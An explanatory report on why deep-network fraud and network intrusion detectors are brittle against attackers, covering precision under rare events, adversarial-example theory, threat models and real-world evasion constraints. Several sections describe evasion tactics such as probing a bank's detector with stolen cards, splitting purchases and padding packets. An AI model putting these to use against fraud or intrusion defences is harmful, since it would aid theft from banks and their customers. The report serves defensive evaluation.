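# How brittle deep networks fail against attackers in fraud detection and network intrusion detection

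## What does it mean for a detector to be brittle?

Banks use machine learning to find a few fraudulent payments among a very large number of legitimate ones, and network operators use it to find a few malicious connections between computers among a very large number of harmless ones. Both use a classifier, a model trained on past examples to recognize combinations of measurements that tend to go with fraud or attacks. The classifier gives each new payment or connection a score. A detector is a classifier together with its decision threshold, the score above which an event counts as malicious.

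A model is brittle if it is accurate on ordinary inputs but tends to fail on inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly. Some detectors are deep networks, which are models that pass their input through several layers of simple calculations. In 2013, researchers working with images found that a deep network that recognised ordinary photographs very well could fail on a photograph altered so slightly that no human viewer would see the difference. Brittleness is a problem for fraud and intrusion detectors because the people they should catch choose part of the input. For example, a thief picks the amount and the shop, and an intruder picks how fast to send data and in what quantities.

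### From an event to an alert

The raw record of a card payment holds little more than an amount, a merchant, a time and a type of card. Whether €400 at an electronics shop is suspicious depends on whose card it is. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) explains that fraud detectors therefore usually work on aggregated features, which combine many transactions into numbers that describe a customer's habits. One such feature might be the ratio of the current amount to the customer's average. For the €400 purchase, this ratio is 10 if the customer normally spends €40 and 1 if the customer normally spends €400.

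Software next puts all the features on a comparable scale. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, standardises each numerical column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It turns each categorical column, such as the type of card, into a group of on-off columns. This makes records wider, so the 392 raw columns in IEEE-CIS, a public set of 590,540 online transactions, become 537.

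The neural network in that benchmark is small, with two hidden layers. Each unit in these layers computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then outputs a single number, the estimated probability of fraud, and the threshold determines whether that number leads to the payment being flagged or let through. Because fraud is rare, training penalises mistakes on fraudulent records more heavily than mistakes on legitimate ones.

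Signature-based intrusion detection, an older method that needs no machine learning, compares traffic with a database of known attacks, so it is ineffective against an attack that nobody has recorded yet. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, contrasts it with anomaly-based systems, which use machine learning to detect departures from normal traffic. ("NIDS" stands for network intrusion detection system.) The label "anomaly-based" is a little loose. Much of the research, including Alatawi's, trains models on labelled examples of both attacks and normal traffic, so these models also depend partly on known attacks.

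The model's input is generally a summary of the traffic. A flow is a series of packets between the same two addresses and ports under the same protocol, and a monitoring device can describe it in a few numbers: how long it lasted, how many packets and bytes went each way, and which control flags appeared. As with a payment, the model turns these numbers into a score, and a score above the threshold raises an alert.

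More than 85% of the large banks under European supervision use AI in some form, according to *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a European Central Bank (ECB) representative on its Supervisory Board. That figure covers everything from contract review to customer support. Fewer banks use AI for fraud detection. The ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) brought together 13 banks, ten of which used AI against fraud. Those ten made up about 26% of the large supervised banks that reported such a system in production, which implies a total of about 38. That is roughly a third of the 110 banks that *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) gives for the 2024 data collection.

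Not all of these systems are deep networks. Singh and colleagues describe a small workshop sample in which banks used both neural networks and models built from decision trees to detect fraud. The models generate alerts in real time, and human investigators follow them up. Each investigator can handle only a limited number of alerts, which restricts much of what a defender can do about evasion.

### Why most alerts are false

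Four counts describe a detector's performance. True positives (TP) are malicious events that raised an alert, and false negatives (FN) are malicious events that did not. False positives (FP) are harmless events that raised an alert, and true negatives (TN) are harmless events that did not. Recall is the share of malicious events that raise an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that come from malicious events. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert.

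Precision is the share of alerts that are real, while the false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alert. When malicious events are rare, a detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have very low precision. Suppose a network carries 1,000,000 flows, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 99 of those 100 with a false-positive rate of 1%. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless flows, so only 99 of the 10,098 alerts staff receive are real, a precision of about 1%. The table compares this detector with a useless one that never raises an alert.

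| Measure | Formula | Working detector | Silent detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 99% | 0% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% | 0% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.98% | undefined |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all events | 99.00% | 99.99% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and TN / (TN + FP) | 99% | 50% |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.019 | 0 |

The silent detector has the higher accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which gives the two classes equal weight, ranks the detectors correctly but still gives 99% to a system whose alerts are false 99 times in 100. Only precision and the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, reflect the workload created by false alerts. For half of the alerts to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundredth of its original value. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate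 Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument for intrusion detection and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor.

Fraud data are similarly imbalanced. One public dataset that Zeng and colleagues use contains 284,807 real card transactions, of which 0.17% are fraudulent, so a model that calls every payment legitimate is 99.83% accurate. In another, IEEE-CIS, the fraud rate is 3.5%. For this reason, they rank models mainly by PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. A model that ranks every fraud above every legitimate payment gets an area of 1. A random ranking gets an area about equal to the fraud rate, which is 0.0017 on the card data and 0.035 on IEEE-CIS. A PR-AUC of 0.5 is therefore a much greater improvement on chance on the card data than on IEEE-CIS,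 and scores from different datasets can't be compared directly. PR-AUC also doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold, and a bank has to run its system at one.

A defender can lower the threshold to catch malicious events that an attacker has pushed below it, but this also flags more harmless events. Suppose attackers reshape 50 of the 100 malicious flows in the earlier example of a million flows so that they score just under the threshold. If lowering the threshold enough to catch them again raises the false-positive rate from 1% to an assumed 5%, false alarms rise from 9,999 to 49,995. That is about 800 extra false alarms for each recovered attack, and more than 3,300 extra hours of work at five minutes per alert. The actual increase depends on how many harmless flows scored a little under the old threshold, which can be a great many on a busy network. In card fraud, false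 alarms also affect customers, whose legitimate payments the bank holds or declines. Attackers can then try to get under the new threshold too.

### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered deliberately so that a model misclassifies it. Write *f* for the detector and *x* for the list of feature values of a malicious event, which the detector labels correctly. An adversarial example is then

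x* = x + δ, with f(x*) = legitimate and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The list δ contains the change to each feature, ‖δ‖ measures the overall size of the change, and ε is the largest size the evaluator allows. Alatawi defines the term in essentially this way. An evasion is an attack that uses such an input to get a malicious event past a working model.

The definition doesn't specify how to measure size. The L∞ norm, which is commonly used, takes the largest change to any single feature, so every feature may change a little. Zeng and colleagues use it with ε = 0.1, which for a standardised column means a tenth of a standard deviation. The L0 norm counts how many features have changed, and Lunghi and colleagues point out that it suits cases where an attacker has access to only some of the features. For images, the size is limited so that a person would still see the same picture. That reason doesn't carry over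 to payments, where a numerically tiny change can produce an impossible record, such as a purchase with a negative amount. An altered payment or connection matters in these two fields if it can exist and still do its harm, and the size of δ is only a rough guide to that.

Why should small changes have large effects? A linear model, the simplest kind of classifier, shows the mechanism. Its score is a weighted sum of the features,

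s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀ + b,

and it labels an event malicious when *s* is above zero. Say there are 100 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and that a certain malicious event scores +0.6. Now move each feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. Each move takes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 off the score, which is next to nothing. A hundred of them take off 1.0. The score drops from +0.6 to −0.4 and the event passes as legitimate, although no feature has changed by more than 0.1.

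In general, the largest possible shift in the score is ε times the sum of the absolute weights of the features an attacker can change, so it grows with the number of those features. If the attacker can change only 20 of the 100 features, the score falls by at most 0.2, and the event at +0.6 still raises an alert. The attacker would need to change 60 features to bring the score down to zero.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each feature moves up or down by 0.1 on a coin toss, most of the hundred effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.1, a tenth as much as under the deliberate change. For the event's score to fall from +0.6 to zero, at least 80 of the 100 features would have to move in the harmful direction, which happens less than once in a billion tries. The ratio between the deliberate and the random effect grows with the square root of the number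 of features. A model can therefore pass a test with random noise and still be highly vulnerable to an attacker.

### Why deep networks behave this way

At first, many researchers blamed adversarial examples on the nonlinearity of deep networks. Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), suspected that the examples sat in rare pockets of the input space that ordinary data almost never reach.

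In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued the opposite, that modern networks are too linear. Their units take weighted sums and pass them on mostly unchanged, because such networks are easy to train. Over short distances, the whole network therefore behaves much like the weighted sum above. If so, an attacker should be able to find a harmful change with one calculation, by working out which direction of change in each input raises the model's error and moving every input a fixed step that way. This is called the fast gradient sign method. On images of handwritten digits, a step of a quarter of the pixel range made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Later methods take many smaller steps and recalculate the direction after each.

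Small effects do accumulate, but this does not fully explain brittleness. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin constructed linear classifiers that have many inputs but are not brittle. They argue that brittleness arises when the boundary between two classes tilts towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Having many inputs makes a large shift possible, but only with certain weights, and the linear account does not explain why training should produce those weights.

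Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues offered an explanation for brittleness in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, stable or not. Robust patterns still predict the label after a small worst-case change to the input. Other patterns predict it very well on ordinary data, but a tiny change can make them indicate the wrong label. A network trained only for accuracy will use both kinds.

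In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", each training image from a standard ten-class set was altered slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled with that class. To a person, the images looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "ship". Yet a new network trained only on these images classified about 63% of unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The small alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. This also helps explain why an input that fools one model often fools another, because both have learned the same fragile patterns.

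Later work has weakened this claim. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not fool other networks and taught a new network nothing useful, so at least some adversarial examples are just errors of one model. Li, Wang, Guo and colleagues found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that the fragile patterns lose most of their usefulness when networks learn by other methods, without labels. This suggests that the patterns are more a by-product of one way of training than facts about the data. Gorton and Lewis propose another cause in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which is that networks pack more concepts into a layer than it has units, and the concepts interfere with each other. Researchers have not agreed on an explanation. The two older ones remain partial accounts,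 one of how a small change can have a large effect and the other of what that change often acts on.

All of these experiments used images or toy models, and the two ideas do not apply equally well to payments and network flows. An ordinary photograph has around 150,000 input values, while IEEE-CIS has 537 columns and the card dataset has 30. If the linear example had 30 features with the same weights, the same small changes would shift the score by 0.3, and the malicious event would stay above the threshold. Many of the 537 IEEE-CIS columns are also on-off categories, which cannot change by a tenth. Accumulation alone should therefore have less effect here than in images, unless a model relies heavily on a few columns.

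Fragile patterns seem the more serious worry. Lunghi and colleagues mention the danger of highly predictive but brittle features that an attacker could alter without people noticing. For example, if last year's fraudsters mostly bought at night, the hour of purchase predicts fraud well, and training will give it weight. But the hour only reflects those fraudsters' habits and doesn't make a payment fraudulent, so a thief can change it by waiting until morning.

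### Noise, drift and an opponent

Inputs also change for reasons that have nothing to do with attacks. Some changes are noise, such as when sensors drop packets or clerks mistype fields. Others are slower changes in ordinary behaviour, known as concept drift. Customers move house or start shopping online, and an office installs backup software that sends large files every night. Lunghi and colleagues stress that a fraud system has to adapt to concept drift continuously. Yet Singh and colleagues report that none of the 13 banks in the ECB workshops lets a model keep learning by itself after deployment. The models at those banks therefore adapt only when people update them, although customers and criminals keep changing their behaviour between updates.

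Drift can do as much damage as an attack, but it is undirected, so some of it causes missed fraud and some causes false alarms. An attacker seeks only the errors that help them. A defender can estimate the harm from drift by training on older months and testing on newer ones. Drift and manipulation are harder to distinguish when fraudsters who know nothing about the model change their methods because their cards keep getting blocked. This change looks like drift in the data, even though an opponent caused it.

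The tests for these problems do not substitute for one another. Zeng and colleagues split their datasets at random and treat them as static, so their results cover attacks and leave drift aside. The usual test on held-out past data covers neither. It estimates the average error over events as they happened to occur, while robustness against changes of size ε concerns the average of the *worst* error within reach of each event:

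ordinary error: average of loss(f(x), y)

error under attack: average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(x + δ), y)

Here *y* is the true label and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The second quantity can never be smaller than the first, but the first is little help in predicting how much larger the second is. Nobody can search every possible δ, so experimenters run particular attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of altered malicious inputs that the detector labels legitimate. This rate can be low because the model is robust or because the attack is weak.

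Even without adversarial perturbation, a detector's average recall can overstate how well it performs against an attacker who chooses which events to send. A detector with 99% recall misses one malicious event in a hundred. If an intruder finds one that gets through and can repeat it a thousand times, the detector's recall on those thousand events is zero.

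## What can an attacker know, change and observe?

A threat model states what an intruder knows about the detector, which parts of the traffic they can alter, and whether they can tell when an attempt has failed. How hard it is to find a flow that gets past the detector depends on these assumptions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without a threat model. An attacker with no limits could defeat any detector by corrupting the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a defender has to say which attackers the claim covers.

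### The four parts of a threat model

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which this report calls powers. Feedback, meaning what the attacker learns from each attempt, falls between knowledge and capabilities. It deserves its own category in fraud and intrusion detection because an attacker may be able to send any number of inputs without ever learning how the detector labelled them.

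An attacker usually wants to cause a missed detection, which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes as a violation of the system's integrity. An attacker may instead want to make the system unusable, which Lunghi and colleagues note is possible with a flood of false positives. A third possible goal is to extract private information about the training data or the model.

Evasion and poisoning usually serve the first goal, but they require different capabilities. To evade a model already in use, an attacker only has to control their own payments or traffic. Poisoning requires influence over the training data, which is harder to get. Model theft means working out a model's parameters or structure from its outputs, so it depends mostly on feedback. It is often a step towards evasion, since the attacker can use the copy as a surrogate and test attacks on it without the defender seeing them.

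The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe how much an attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the model's weights and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and sees at most its outputs. A grey-box attacker falls in between and may know, for example, which features the model uses but not its weights.

Black-box attackers also differ in the feedback they receive. Suppose a change to a payment lowers its fraud score from 0.93 to 0.88. An attacker who sees the scores knows that the change helped and can push further in that direction, while one who sees only "declined" both times learns much less. According to NIST, recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is a small number for someone testing an online image service but a very large one for someone who may lose a stolen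 card with each query.

### What a card thief controls

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, a paper that proposes an attack on card-fraud detectors, divide a transaction into three groups of features:

x = (x_c, x_k, x_u)

The fraudster controls x_c, which includes the transaction amount. They know x_k, such as the card number, but cannot change it. They do not know x_u, which consists mainly of aggregated features that the bank computes from past transactions on the card and at the shop's payment terminal.

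Some features belong to more than one of these groups. One example is the ratio of the current amount to the customer's average. The fraudster chooses the amount but doesn't see the average, so the same purchase may pass on one card and fail on another.

A determined fraudster can find out more. Earlier studies of attacks on one banking fraud detector assumed that the fraudster had put malware on the victim's device and could read the victim's past payments. Lunghi and colleagues point out that this takes much more work than stealing or cloning a card, and that the fraudster has to do it for every victim. The fraudster still can't see the terminal's history, such as how many frauds the shop has had lately.

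Evaluators can restrict what an attacker may change in a test. Zeng and colleagues use a mutability mask, which multiplies each proposed change by one or zero, so features marked zero keep their original values. In their loan data, applicants can misreport their income but cannot edit the credit bureau's records. On the IEEE-CIS payments, adding the mask removed most of the attacks that had fooled the model with valid records, but it did not reduce their number on the loan data. The damage depends on how heavily the model relies on features the attacker can change.

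### Every probe is a fraud attempt

A fraudster can query the bank's detector only by attempting a payment, whereas the attacker in most research on images can test many variants of a picture before using one that works. If the payment passes, the fraud has succeeded, but if it fails, the bank may block the card. The fraudster therefore has to divide a limited supply of cards between trying new kinds of payment and repeating a kind that has already passed. For this reason, Lunghi and colleagues measure their attack by its average success from the first fraud onwards, including failures while it is learning.

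Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, give a formula for the cost of probing a system that punishes suspicious inputs:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Every query costs the attacker a small amount c₀, and a flagged query costs a much larger amount c_flagged, such as the loss of an account. In a test of five standard black-box attacks on an image classifier, the classifier flagged at least half of each attack's queries. The most efficient attack needed a median of 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. At that rate, a fraudster who lost a card with each flagged query would lose 244 cards to disguise one purchase.

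The true number for payments could be lower, since a fraudster has far fewer features to adjust than an image has pixels. But these attacks start from a single fixed image and trace the model's decision boundary around it. A fraudster who changes cards also changes the hidden history behind the payment, so some of what they learned with the last card may no longer apply.

Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned several attacks to make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, in some cases by making far more unflagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that the unflagged queries are also a burden on the attacker, since there can be millions of them for every hundred flagged ones. No fraudster could make millions of payments. But in card fraud, an unflagged test payment can cover its own cost, because the fraudster receives the goods.

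A disguised payment doesn't have to look normal to a person. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) doubt that many real attackers must hide their changes from human eyes, though work on images often assumes they must. One of their examples is someone who streams a boxing match illegally. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the video only has to get past an automatic filter and the viewers want to see the fight.

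Card fraud is similar, because investigators see only the payments that the model scores as most suspicious. A purchase that any investigator would find bizarre escapes review if its score is low. How the payment looks to a person does matter if it raises an alert, or when the cardholder reads the statement, though by then the goods may be gone.

### Fifty stolen cards

Suppose a fraudster has 50 stolen cards, and the bank blocks each card the first time it detects a fraudulent use. Let *q* be the probability that a single attempt evades the detector. A card yields at least one success with probability q, at least two with probability q², and so on. The expected number of successes per card is therefore

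q + q² + q³ + … = q / (1 − q).

At q = 0.2 this is 0.25 successful frauds per card, or 12.5 from all 50 cards. At q = 0.8 it is 4 per card, or 200 in total. A fourfold rise in the chance of evasion produces sixteen times as many successful frauds because each success leaves the fraudster with a working card for another try. Raising q further to 0.9 would bring the total to 450.

A fraudster can therefore gain by sacrificing most of the cards to learn how the detector behaves. At q = 0.2 a card lasts 1.25 attempts on average, so 45 cards allow about 56 probes, about 11 of which succeed. If the fraudster learns from those probes how to reach q = 0.8, the last five cards yield about 20 more successes. The total of about 31 is two and a half times the number expected without learning. Only experiments can show whether 56 answers of "accepted" or "declined" are enough to learn that much.

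The example assumes that q is the same for every card and every attempt, that attempts are independent, and that all successes are worth the same. It also assumes that the bank reacts at once, that the model never changes, and that only detection stops a card from being used. The last assumption matters a great deal when the fraudster is skilled. If a spending limit or an alert cardholder stops every card after three uses, the total falls by about half, to 97.6, at q = 0.8, but barely changes, to 12.4, at q = 0.2.

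Real feedback is also slower and less clear. Lunghi and colleagues (2023) explain that investigators may examine a payment after the bank has accepted it and then block the card. An accepted payment is therefore weak evidence that the fraudster has found a safe pattern. Automatic checks also limit how quickly anyone can use a card, giving the bank more time to update its model before the fraudster has finished learning about the old one.

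### Attackers on a network

Someone who attacks a company's server from outside controls one end of the connection. They choose when to send packets and how large to make them, but the flow record also includes the server's replies, which they can influence only indirectly. An intruder who infects a machine inside the company and connects it to their own server controls both ends. In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2022) treat control of a machine inside the network as the typical starting point.

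Disguised traffic must still accomplish the intruder's goal. For example, copying 10 GB of files out of a company in 1 MB flows takes 10,000 flows. These flows are small but numerous, and spreading them out to hide their number slows the theft.

Apruzzese and colleagues examine how an attacker could obtain five powers: access to the training data, knowledge of the features, knowledge of the trained model, feedback from the detector, and the ability to alter either the traffic or the feature values computed from it. An expert can easily guess some of the features, such as flow duration and byte counts, because most detectors summarise traffic in similar ways. The trained model is much harder to reach because it runs on one of the best-protected machines in the network. To change feature values directly, an attacker would need control of the detector's own software, so a realistic attacker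 has to change the traffic.

The intruder also gets little feedback. A detector sends its alerts to a console that only security staff can read, so the intruder may never learn that one appeared. If the company also blocks suspicious traffic automatically, the intruder can check which connections reach an outside machine and infer that the detector flagged the others. This works only if the intruder knows that the detector controls the blocking, because connections can fail for other reasons. Each probe also adds odd traffic that another defence might detect, and spacing the probes out to avoid this can take days or weeks.

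The attacker Apruzzese and colleagues consider most realistic alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. Many experiments have assumed far stronger attackers. In 18 of the 39 attack scenarios that Apruzzese and colleagues list from research published up to March 2021, the attacker knows the trained model completely, and in another seven the attacker can query it without limit. Only five of the 39 involve changes to actual traffic.

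Two kinds of attacker have more than this. The first is an insider. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) criticises a study in which a nurse or doctor evades a model that looks for improper access to patient records. The study assumes that this person knows everything about the model and at least 30% of a week's access log, or about 24,700 entries. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 entries. A member of the IT staff might have such knowledge, but Eykholt and colleagues argue that this person could bypass the detector altogether.

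That reply is convincing when the attacker is an administrator who can switch the detector off. It is weaker when the attacker is an employee who can read the model's files but not change them, and could sell the contents to outsiders.

The second kind of attacker owns a copy of the detector. If a company uses a commercial product, an intruder can buy the same one and test unlimited traffic against it without alerting the company. The intruder first has to find out which product the company uses, and the company's settings and normal traffic may differ from those in the test.

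An attacker can learn a lot from a copy of a detector. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack on the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, which anyone can install. Researchers fed the detector their own pages to work out its algorithm and most important features, then disguised a malicious page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Card thieves have no obvious equivalent, because a copy of a bank's fraud software would lack the customer histories that many of its features depend on.

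### How much knowledge should a test assume?

Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security engineering, is that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning and recommend testing against an attacker with full knowledge. A model that withstands this attacker will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) states that white-box access allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a somewhat lower minimum, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it.

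Eykholt and colleagues think that this standard has held back useful defences. It treats the model as if it stood alone, so a defence has to be nearly perfect and work inside the model. All 31 evasion defences in a widely available IBM toolkit either modify the model or filter its inputs. Yet an attacker without full knowledge has to probe the system first, and probing is often conspicuous. Tests in which the attacker has the model from the start don't measure a defender's ability to detect this probing.

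Lunghi and colleagues (2025) argue that a skilled attacker might obtain any single secret, but that a method that takes great effort for each card cannot do much damage to a payment system. They therefore take a middle position, in which the fraudster knows how the bank constructs its features and what general kind of model it uses, but not the model's weights, which change over time, or the history of each card.

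The argument from scale is much stronger for card histories than for weights. Unless the bank is breached, a fraudster has to steal histories one victim at a time, and knowing one customer's history is little help in guessing another's. The weights are the same for every card, so stealing them once would help with every card. At the banks in the ECB workshops, the weights change only when people update the model.

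Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep something secret if, like an encryption key, it is easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract through queries. The weights of a fraud model don't meet either condition very well. A new model trained on similar data is likely to share many of the old one's weaknesses, and attackers can learn something about the model from which payments it accepts or declines. A bank should therefore plan for the weights to leak, but it can reasonably assume that most card histories will stay hidden.

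What an attacker knows and what an attacker can change are also separate assumptions. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) lets its attacker alter merchant categories and self-reported income but not a date of birth or the age of an account, and still gives that attacker full knowledge of the model. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it would probably overestimate losses. Lunghi and colleagues warned in 2023 that a bank which overestimates the threat may give up accuracy for robustness it does not need, and so raise more false alarms and miss more ordinary fraud. To estimate losses, a bank needs a second test in which the attacker has only what a fraudster could obtain when working with thousands of cards.

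The table compares the two settings with image classification as researchers usually study it.

| | Image classification | Card fraud | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label, or a chosen one | An accepted fraudulent payment | Malicious traffic without an alert |
| What the attacker controls | Every pixel | Payment details such as the amount | Timing, size and number of packets from their own machines |
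| What the attacker usually cannot see | Nothing in the input | Card and terminal histories | The exact features and the trained model |
| Feedback | An immediate label or score | Acceptance or refusal, sometimes a later block | Usually none, sometimes signs of blocking |
| Cost of a failed probe | A little computing time or a small fee | Often the card | A possible alert and loss of the foothold |
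| Private testing | Easy on the attacker's own copy | Difficult without customer data | Possible with a purchased copy of the product |
| What must survive the change | The picture's appearance to a person | The transfer of money or goods | The working of the attack |
| Human review | Assumed for every image | Only the most suspicious payments | Mostly traffic that raises an alert |

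## When does a fooled model mean a working attack?

In most experiments on fraud and intrusion detectors, researchers alter the numbers that the model takes as input, rather than an actual payment or packet, and check whether the label changes. If it does, the model has misclassified those numbers, but an attacker benefits only if some real payment or connection would produce them and still achieve the attacker's goal.

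The problem space consists of real payments and packets, and the feature space consists of the lists of numbers computed from them. An attacker has to succeed in the problem space, because that is where money and files are stolen.

### From packets to numbers and back

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write the conversion from one space to the other as a function called the feature mapping:

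φ(z) = x

Here *z* is a real object, such as a series of packets, and *x* is its list of feature values. The defender's software computes φ for every event. An attacker who has found feature values that fool the model must then build an object that has them, which is usually much harder than computing φ.

Different objects can have the same features. A record of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes could describe ten packets of 500 bytes, or five of 900 and five of 100. This ambiguity doesn't stop an attacker, who only has to find one series of packets that works. The bigger problem is that some lists of numbers match no object at all. A record with 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and a mean packet size of 450 bytes is impossible, because 5,000 divided by 10 is 500. If an attack fools the model by lowering only the mean, no real traffic could produce the altered record.

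An attacker can usually turn altered image features back into an image, because the features are the pixels themselves and almost any small change to their values is still valid once rounded. The features of a network flow are summaries of its packets, computed through steps such as counting the packets and finding the largest. The model's gradient shows an attacker which features to raise or lower, but it doesn't extend back through those steps to show which packets to change.

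Some mappings from packets to model inputs can be reversed. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) uses PANDA, an attack framework that turns 235 packets into a greyscale image. Each row of the image holds 235 bits that describe one packet's timing, addresses, ports and length, so software can recover those details from the image. The attack changes only the 32 bits per packet that record the time since the previous packet.

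Much or all of the attack's effect disappeared when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as a packet file and read it back in. They had to round the times to whole microseconds and make every timestamp later than the one before, which undid part of the change. In their example, the detector's scores returned almost to their original malicious values. One of their two proposed defences caught 99.7% of the altered samples, but they tested it on the unsaved versions, so that figure doesn't cover traffic that has been through a packet file or a network with its own delays.

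### Four conditions for a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints that an altered object must satisfy. *Available transformations* are the changes the attacker can make. *Preserved semantics* means the object still does what the attacker needs, which an evaluator checks with tests. *Plausibility* means the object would look genuine to a person inspecting it. *Robustness to preprocessing* means the change survives automatic steps that involve no machine learning, such as filters and format checks. In an extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace this last term with "absent artifacts".

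The table applies the four constraints to the two kinds of detector.

| Constraint | Network flow | Card payment |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Delaying, padding or splitting packets sent from the attacker's own machines | Choosing the amount, the shop and the time |
| Preserved semantics | The stolen files still arrive, or the attack still works | The payment still buys goods worth stealing |
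| Plausibility | Matters if an analyst examines the traffic | Matters if an investigator or the cardholder looks at the payment |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives clock rounding and firewalls that reassemble or drop odd packets | The payment passes format checks and spending limits |

Satisfying these constraints usually changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η. If T is the sequence of changes made to the real object, then

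φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where δ is the change the attacker wanted.

If the earlier flow of 10 packets and 5,000 bytes lasts two seconds, its mean packet size is 500 bytes and its rate is 2,500 bytes a second. To lower the mean to 400 bytes and change nothing else, the attacker would have to send the same data in 12.5 packets, which is impossible. If we ignore packet headers, the attacker can reach a mean of 400 by adding 200 bytes of filler and sending 13 packets. But this also changes the recorded packet count to 13, the total to 5,200 bytes and the rate to 2,600 bytes a second.

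In payment fraud, too, changing one feature can change others. If a card's average payment is €40, a fraudster who splits a €400 purchase into four payments of €100 cuts the ratio of each payment to the average from 10 to 2.5. But by the fourth payment, the number of payments on the card in the past hour has risen from one to four. These side effects can raise or lower the model's score, and an attacker usually can't calculate them in advance, so they have to test variants.

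Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if some list of feature values within the feature-space limits fools the model. They also prove that such a list guarantees a real attack if the attacker knows how to build a valid object for any permitted combination of feature values. An attacker can do this when editing pixels but seldom when sending packets.

A test in feature space can therefore rule out real attacks, though it can't confirm them by itself. To rule them out, the search must be thorough and its limits no tighter than the attacker's own. The usual cap on the size of the change is often too tight. For example, it could exclude doubling the length of a connection because that is a large change in feature space, even if an intruder can do it.

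These constraints do not always make attacks rare. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their approach on a detector of malicious Android apps, using about 170,000 apps. They took working code from harmless apps and inserted it into malicious ones, behind a condition that was never true, so it never ran. Except where their editing software failed, they produced an undetected version of every malicious app the detector had caught, taking a few minutes per app on average.

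Their attacker knew everything about the model, which was a simple linear one. An app also has plenty of room for code that does nothing, while a payment has no room for filler. A network flow has a little, because an intruder can pad packets, but the padding increases the byte counts that the detector reads.

### How many adversarial examples are impossible?

To test validity, an evaluator has to turn these general constraints into rules about particular features. *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues, 2024) uses four kinds. Mutability rules hold constant the features that an attacker cannot change. Value rules limit each feature to its possible range. For example, the time-to-live field, which limits how many routers a packet can pass through, cannot exceed 255, so a packet with a value of 257 is impossible. Dependency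 rules keep related features, such as a flow's duration, packet count and average gap between packets, consistent with each other. Distribution rules keep the altered values statistically close to ordinary traffic.

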